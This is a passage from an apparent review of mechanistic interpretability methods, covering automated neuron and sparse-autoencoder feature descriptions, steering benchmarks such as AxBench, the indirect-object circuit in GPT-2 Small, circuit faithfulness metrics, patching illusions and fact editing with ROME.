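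The original scores were high because OpenAI computed each one from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was highly active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake will lower the score only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The description will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names. In the sample of 300, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow could hide a relationship that holds across the whole collection.

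The second test was activation patching. If a neuron's description is "years", and the model continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", then giving the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model produce "2001". Huang and colleagues built such tasks around numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which together covered 27 per cent of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles into kilometres and naming a country's capital. Since a single neuron might be too small a unit, they patched whole sets of neurons. They chose each set by how well a relevant description had scored, by how strongly the neurons' activations correlated with the relevant tokens in the test inputs, or at random.

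The neurons chosen by description changed the model's answers no more often than random ones on every task except the one with number neurons. The neurons chosen by their activations changed the answers far more often on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked by activations accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of patching the whole layer.

This comparison doesn't fit a simple contrast between correlational and causal evidence, because the successful selection method was itself correlational, though it had the advantage of using activations on the same inputs as the test. The information that pointed to the causes was present in the recordings but missing from the written descriptions, which summarise a handful of extreme examples in a vague phrase. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the words "related to", and it is hard to tell which inputs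 a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" excludes.

Using neurons as the unit also contributed to the poor result. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the behaviour as its description implied. Information was so spread out that a probe trained on the activations of 16 random neurons did almost as well (F1 of 0.69) as one trained on the 16 neurons with the best-matching descriptions (0.73). Sparse autoencoders might do better, since they are meant to find directions that each stand for one thing.

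### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the whole procedure on models with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. Two others had the trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these kept the trained vectors that represent tokens, and the other replaced those too. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that no token had a consistent representation. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

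In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores at every layer tested, while the control scored near chance. Their reconstruction measures were often similar too. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Descriptions of features in random networks can be correct. In one random network, a feature was active on the word "papers" in academic, legal and industrial contexts, and its description correctly named the word. Each token has its own vector, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing the differences between tokens, so an autoencoder can still pick out individual words. But a network with random weights can't predict text, so a good description of one of its features cannot be evidence of a mechanism that training produced.

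Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where features that spread over many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still fit a description. The average description score doesn't show this difference because features for a single word are easy to describe.

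Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead, leaving the language model intact. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at a random value and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. A third version could adjust its directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

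The third version came close to full training on every measure. In one design of autoencoder, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after full training. In another, its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. The fully random versions explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance, and when the encoder weights were random, only about 30 per cent of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But in the task of finding the single feature that best detected a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, fixed random directions and full training both scored 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

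The near-tie between the third version and full training is limited evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the third version can still learn a great deal. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can consist of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts learned direction. In 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that matters is far above chance. The fully random versions are a cleaner test, and they support Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores on the usual measures are not enough to certify a set of features.

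One of those measures was an intervention in which the researchers took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. Fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at the higher levels of activity, those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the third version scored as much as 0.78. A trained selection step chose which features to transfer, and it can combine random directions into a fairly precise edit if it has enough of them. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the combination of features, but only weak evidence that the individual features are units of the model's own computation.

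### Detecting a concept and steering with it

If a feature stands for a concept, we would expect it both to detect the concept and to be a good way of producing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) measured both abilities for 500 concepts per layer, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automated descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models.

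For detection, a method had to distinguish texts that express the concept from texts that do not, including some that used a word associated with the concept in a different sense. For steering, the researchers added the method's direction to the activations while the model followed an ordinary instruction. A language model then gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that only repeats "bridge" scores zero for a concept about bridges. For each method and concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

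| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The difference between average activations with and without the concept worked equally well for detection and more than twice as well for steering. This is probably because a probe may also give weight to signals that only help it interpret other signals. Adding that combination of signals to the activations may not resemble what happens when the concept is present. Even without access to the model's internals, a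 classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a text reached a detection score of 0.914.

The two rows for autoencoder features bear most directly on correlational selection. Wu and colleagues normally took each concept from a feature's written description and used that feature to represent it. They also tried choosing, from the whole dictionary, the feature whose activations best separated the labelled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, which fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

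Sparse autoencoders did badly here partly because of their labels. A feature with a misleading description is judged on how well it steers towards a concept it never represented, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract themes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply to *AxBench*, applies the AxBench ratings to two layers of Gemma-2-9B and claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

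### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer another explanation for the poor results, that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which promote the concept in what the model writes next.

To tell them apart, they first need a list of words for each feature. They compare the feature's direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final column, and take the 20 closest tokens. (Researchers call this the logit lens.) The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list, and it comes from recordings alone. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify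 the feature. They then find the highest-ranked token on the feature's list and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p,

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. One run per feature is enough in practice, because on a neutral prompt P is close to zero to begin with.

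Two features of Gemma-2 illustrate the difference. The list for a feature in layer 8 consists of variants of "primary". The feature is active on that word (input score 0.82), but amplifying it barely affects whether the model writes the word (output score 0.000005). The list for a feature in layer 22 consists of variants of "hair". This feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately turns a continuation of "She saw" into a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

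Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both. Descriptions based only on the texts that activate a feature, as in Bills and colleagues' procedure, will suit input features but often misdescribe output features.

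Input features can still affect the model's output. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". We would expect this if later layers use the feature to identify the current word. The feature's low output score means only that it does not promote the words on its own list.

Selecting features by output score improved steering considerably. The first measure of success was the number of words from a feature's list that appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average across all features was about 0.5 to 0.6. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Selection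 also helped among late-layer features alone, where the average rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the improvement did not come only from favouring late layers.

This measure is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words. AxBench is a more independent test because its ratings cover the described concept and the quality of the whole response. Its results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

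| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, as Arad and colleagues measured them without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but the gain is that large only relative to the figures in *AxBench*. Compared with their own unselected features, the selected features scored 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from other differences between the two experiments. The filter also discards features without finding better ones for the same concepts, so the selected average appears to cover fewer concepts than the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting. Even so, selecting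 features by a single intervention that takes little compute improved steering, whereas selecting them by detection accuracy had not.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour were not the best ones for steering. Features whose directions lay close to that of a probe tended to steer about equally well, even when they were not among the top correlates. This may be because autoencoders often split one concept among several features, and a ranking by correlation picks up only some of them.

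### Correlational discovery followed by causal selection

The results so far count against treating a feature's activations or its description as proof of what the feature does, but not against using sparse autoencoders to find candidate features. Mueller and colleagues point out that causal methods can show that an abstraction plays a role in a model's behaviour even if researchers found it through correlations. The causal claim depends on the later test. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the plural features of Pythia-70m in this order, first finding candidates and then testing them causally.

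Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, make the second step systematic. The researcher chooses a behaviour, such as verb agreement, and estimates each feature's indirect effect on it, using gradients because there are too many features to patch one at a time. The circuit includes only the features with large effects and the connections between them. A feature that correlates with plural subjects but has little effect on the verb should drop out. Attribution graphs apply a related idea to features from a different kind of learned dictionary.

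Descriptions can also be based on a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe each feature from the tokens it promotes, which were found either by comparing the feature's direction with the vocabulary or by amplifying the feature and seeing which predictions rise. These descriptions were better at predicting the effects of steering with a feature, while descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting when it is active. Combining the two worked best overall, as one would expect if input and output features are mostly different.

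Causal selection can only choose among the features the autoencoder has learned. If training dropped a property because it contributed little to the activations, or merged two properties that always occur together in the training text, later tests of the features cannot recover the missing property or separate the merged ones. Marks and colleagues address part of this problem by treating the reconstruction error as a separate component to measure how much of a behaviour depends on what the autoencoder failed to capture.

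### What steering shows

Successful steering is interventional evidence. Adding the "hair" direction makes Gemma-2 write about hair, so a researcher can use the direction to control that subject. Joshi and colleagues describe the limits of such evidence for refusal. If setting an activation makes a model refuse, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the test conditions, but not that the activation is the model's mechanism for refusing or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

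Adding a direction to the activations can control a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because later computation depends on whatever vector it is given. In the last layer, ignoring the rescaling that models apply before the output, the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is a weighted sum u·x of the activations x. Adding s times a direction d changes this difference by s(u·d), so any direction for which u·d is not exactly zero will change the choice of verb if s is large enough and has the right sign. In Gemma-2-2B, u·d is typically about 0.02 in size for a random d, if both vectors have length 1, so s = 50 would shift the difference by about 1. A changed verb is therefore weak evidence that d is special. It is much harder to get a fluent, relevant response about a new subject by accident at a moderate strength, so the AxBench score is more informative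 than a count of words.

Strong steering also puts the network into states it does not reach on its own. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well for every method, and Arad and colleagues found that steering too strongly with a "hair" feature produced only the word "hair". Behaviour in such a state may be poor evidence of how the model works in ordinary conditions. In Pythia-70m, setting one feature to a high value promoted plural verbs, although in some sentences the feature normally tracked the wrong noun.

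A failed attempt to steer with a feature is also inconclusive. The feature may be one of several that have the same effect, it may affect the output only in combination with others, or it may identify the current word instead of promoting the next one, as with "primary".

To learn whether Gemma-2 normally uses the "hair" feature, a researcher would have to study unsteered text. An output feature should be active just before the model writes "hair", perhaps on the word "her", and recording activations is enough to check this. If the feature is active there, the researcher can remove it and see whether "hair" becomes less probable. If it is inactive, the model doesn't ordinarily use it to write "hair", even though steering with it still produces more text about hair.

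## Patching and ablation: what interventions on components show and miss

Patching or ablating one component shows whether it affects one output. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers run many such experiments and propose a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they think carries out the behaviour. The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes in GPT-2 Small.

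### From single patches to a circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

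For contrast, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so nothing marks either of the first two people as the right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over contrasting sentences from the same template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the need for a name next. An average over the original sentences would have kept too much information, because they all repeat a name.

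Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it does not reveal which of them passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which delivers the replaced output only to chosen recipients. They began with the logits and found the heads that directly affect the choice of name. Then they looked for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and continued backwards in this way. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

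| Class | Active at | Attends to | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Copy information about "John" into the next column |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Last "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
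| Name movers | Last "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | Last "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Last "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues also used evidence other than interventions to support the role of each class. They found that the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. They also calculated from the weights what each name mover would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

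Patching then showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on where the repeated name first stood, rather than which name it was. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences with different position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop.

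Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

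### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria, including faithfulness, which is whether the circuit can do the task alone. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. They ablated no neurons in this test, so the score covers only attention heads.

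A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that included only one would omit half of what the model uses. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are missing from both. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads in the circuit, then

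incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The score was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found scores as high as 3.09. After those removals, the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name.

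A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. To test each head, Wang and colleagues looked for other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With those other heads removed, removing the head being tested always changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original size, though sometimes by little more.

They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but removing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete one.

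### Causes that hide behind other causes

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated all the known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers speculate that this comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

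Mueller compares such cases to a standard example in the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so on Lewis's definition its breaking depends on neither. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. The backup heads are an example of preemption.

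Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the known causes and look for what takes over. When two causes overdetermine an output, ablating either one alone changes nothing, as in the three-unit network, so the researcher has no known cause to start from. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect, but the effect can be very small if the components feed into a neuron that is already near its maximum. Redundancy may also explain why GPT-2 Small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues ablated the neurons of any single layer after the first, but could not do it when they ablated the neurons of all those layers together.

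Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable, because some kinds of phenomena may be encoded redundantly more often than others. A search that misses redundant causes would then give a biased picture as well as an incomplete one.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Ablating a component in a normal run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Patching its normal activation into a run on a contrasting input tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Removing all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5 per cent, so they are not necessary. Yet in the simpler circuit, which had no backups, the name movers and the heads that feed into them were enough to come within 0.1 of the full model's score.

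The opposite disagreement occurs when a behaviour needs several components at once. For example, in the variant of the three-unit network whose output is the smaller of two units, each of those two units is necessary but not sufficient.

Two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can differ in how hard they are to pass. One restores the circuit's activations in a run on the contrasting prompt, and the other ablates everything outside the circuit in a normal run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the restored activations can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit, so a circuit with missing parts may pass the first test. The second test is harder to pass because information from the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

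### Chains in which dependence does not carry through

Mueller warns that a component often has no effect on the output even though it affects a second component that does, contrary to what a circuit diagram suggests. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

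Circuit searches that keep only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore omit the early steps of a computation. In Pythia-70m, Marks and colleagues found a feature in the fourth layer that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the circuit did not show what that feature was computed from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

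Including every such local effect would make circuits too large to understand. The new circuit already contained features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local effects and using more varied inputs to exclude components that matter only for a few unusual texts.

### Scores that depend on the replacement value

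The indirect object circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent was measured using one way of ablating the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, and left each head in the circuit intact only at the tokens where their explanation gave it a role. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and obtained scores above 100 per cent and below 0 for the same circuit. A score above 100 means that the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by more in the circuit than in the full model, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

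Replacing activations with ones from individual contrasting sentences generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and kept to the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This method best matches Wang and colleagues' explanation. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of these choices, so their scores are hard to compare.

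A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if one averages first and then divides, as Wang and colleagues did. If one instead computes a percentage for each sentence, the scores are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Averaging first hides the fact that the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

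Some of this variation arises because different replacements remove different information. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs directly from the input to an attention head, and the model uses it only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling this connection therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the head needs, so the connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

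Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but the reference circuits assumed zero ablation while the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. They similarly suggest that, for predicting indirect objects, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one who takes this as given and wants to know how the model selects between the names.

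Some differences are harder to explain. The circuit's score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more contrasting sentences, although the number of sentences has nothing to do with how the model finds an indirect object.

### Activations that the network never produces

Replacing activations with their average can produce a state that no input would. Mueller cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle and their mean is the centre, which they never reach when the model runs normally. Patching in activations from a real sentence can cause a similar problem, because the patched component then contains information from one sentence while the components around it contain information from another.

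*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested whether three common intervention methods produce activations unlike natural ones. The first patches along the average difference between two groups of activations, the second uses sparse autoencoders, and the third, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it has a predicted effect on the output. The paper compared altered and natural activations by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, altered activations lay further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations lay from each other. This happened even with methods that change behaviour as predicted, so a successful intervention does not prove that the network stayed in a normal state.

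Interventions unavoidably move a network some way from its normal states, and this can be useful. In the three-unit network, the informative interventions were those that produced combinations of activations missing from the recordings. A new combination becomes a problem when later layers respond to it through a pathway they don't normally use, because the experiment then shows what the network could do rather than what it normally does.

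### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show exactly how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. If h is a component's activation vector, h′ is its vector on another input and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The patch sets h's component along v to match that of h′ and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. For the patch to change the output in the intended way, the component along v must differ between the two inputs and be able to affect the output. But v can get these two properties from unrelated directions.

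Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only h₃ carries the signal from input to output. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and passes it to the output through h₂.

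Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The output of the S-inhibition heads determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. The neurons of layer 8 (counting from 0) lie between these two classes of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that they contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the activations of these neurons along which patching would reverse the information about position. For comparison, they trained another direction in the whole vector in the last column after layer 8. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where 100 per cent means that the right name's logit is, on average, no longer higher than the wrong name's.

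| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| The trained direction among those neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole vector in the last column | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The trained direction in that vector | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

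Patching one direction among the neurons removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which cannot affect the output. The 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers into the column, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity never reach later layers. The direction in the whole column, by contrast, kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which in this case is the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

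The result for the neurons could also mean that the layer contains two directions that both carry information about position but normally cancel out, so that patching one of them upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that strong signals would often cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction does not show that training put anything there.

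Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how the network's activations are arranged, and they argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would also rule out good explanations. In the small network, they split the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives 1.8, a fifth of the way from 1 to 5. The test therefore seems to classify h₃ as an illusion, although h₃ is the unit that carries the signal.

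This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Stretching it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, changes the output to 5, and h₃ passes the test. (A note in the reply says that rescaling would make the direction look even more illusory, but working through the patch gives the opposite result.) The illusory direction also passes, because the network has only one output and the part of any direction that can affect it points along (0, 2, 1). The small network shows how the illusion arises, but the proposed test cannot detect it there. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the neurons affect 768 numbers.

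Wu and colleagues also question whether Makelov and colleagues found anything in the neurons that needs explaining. The patch reversed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find relevant structure. Their own studies often reach much higher figures, around 85 per cent in one case. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that alone rarely reverses the answer. On either reading, the 46.7 per cent reduction does not show that GPT-2 Small uses these neurons to track the order of names.

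The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network are real units. Makelov and colleagues concede that one can redraw the axes of the small network so that the illusory direction carries the signal and the other two form the disconnected and dormant pair. They count the direction in GPT-2 Small as illusory because they take attention heads and layers of neurons to be meaningful units with different functions. Someone who allowed any redrawing across those boundaries would have much less reason to call it an illusion. Their practical advice, which does not depend on settling this, is to search for directions in places through which all the relevant information must pass, such as the whole vector in a column, and to check which earlier components write to a direction and which later ones read it.

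### Where facts are stored and where edits work

The same mechanism bears on a dispute about factual knowledge. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which made "Paris" less probable, and then restored the original activations in one place at a time. The places where this brought "Paris" back pointed to certain layers of neurons. Meng and colleagues also developed an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact by altering one layer's weights. If W is the matrix through which the layer's neurons write to the column, the edit replaces it with

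W + abᵀ.

The vector b makes the change respond to the subject, and the vector a supplies what the model needs to give a new answer, such as "Rome".

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges the practice of treating a successful edit as confirmation that the fact was stored in the edited layer. According to Makelov and colleagues, the paper found that ROME can work even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. A successful edit alone also does not show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edited component is necessary, or that no other location would work as well.

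The three hidden units show how this is possible. Normally h₁ contributes nothing to the output because its output weight is 0. If that weight is changed to 4, the input 1 gives 4 + 1 = 5. The edit works because h₁ varies with the input, even though the network was not using it. Makelov and colleagues found evidence that ROME can work in a similar way. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated its edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that was disconnected from the output, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

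These results show that we cannot infer where a fact is stored from a successful edit. They also count against choosing where to edit by tracing alone. However, the traced layers may still play a part in recalling the fact. Tracing tests which activations can restore the original answer, while editing tests where changing the weights can override it, which may be possible in many places. Mueller suggests that part of the mismatch may also come from tracing, if redundancy leads researchers to miss some of the components involved.

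An edit that works through a route the model did not previously use is not necessarily a problem for someone who only wants to change the model's answer. It may still be a poor edit, because changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it.

### Null results and positive controls

When an intervention changes nothing, the component may have no effect, or the intervention may have been too weak or badly aimed to reveal one. A positive control helps distinguish these cases by applying the same method where an effect should occur. The study that failed to correct medical answers by steering had such a control, in which the same code was able to steer refusals.

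In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) describe a case where such a control fails. They studied Qwen3.5-4B as it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate from the activations with 96.6 per cent accuracy. A probe for the eventual answer reached only 22.1 per cent, close to the chance level of 18.6. To test whether the activations controlled the answer, Han and colleagues steered them along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for another candidate.

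Before interpreting the results, Han and colleagues tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where steering towards another candidate should change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. Steering elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was running, but the method could not produce the effect it was meant to detect. They therefore called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the activations control the answer. Without this test, they might have reported that the direction has no causal role.

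Correlational null results need controls too. Han and colleagues' probe had low accuracy at predicting the model's eventual answer, so they tested whether it could detect an artificial signal for that answer added to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7 per cent. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that size and form, but the model might encode its answer more weakly or in another way.

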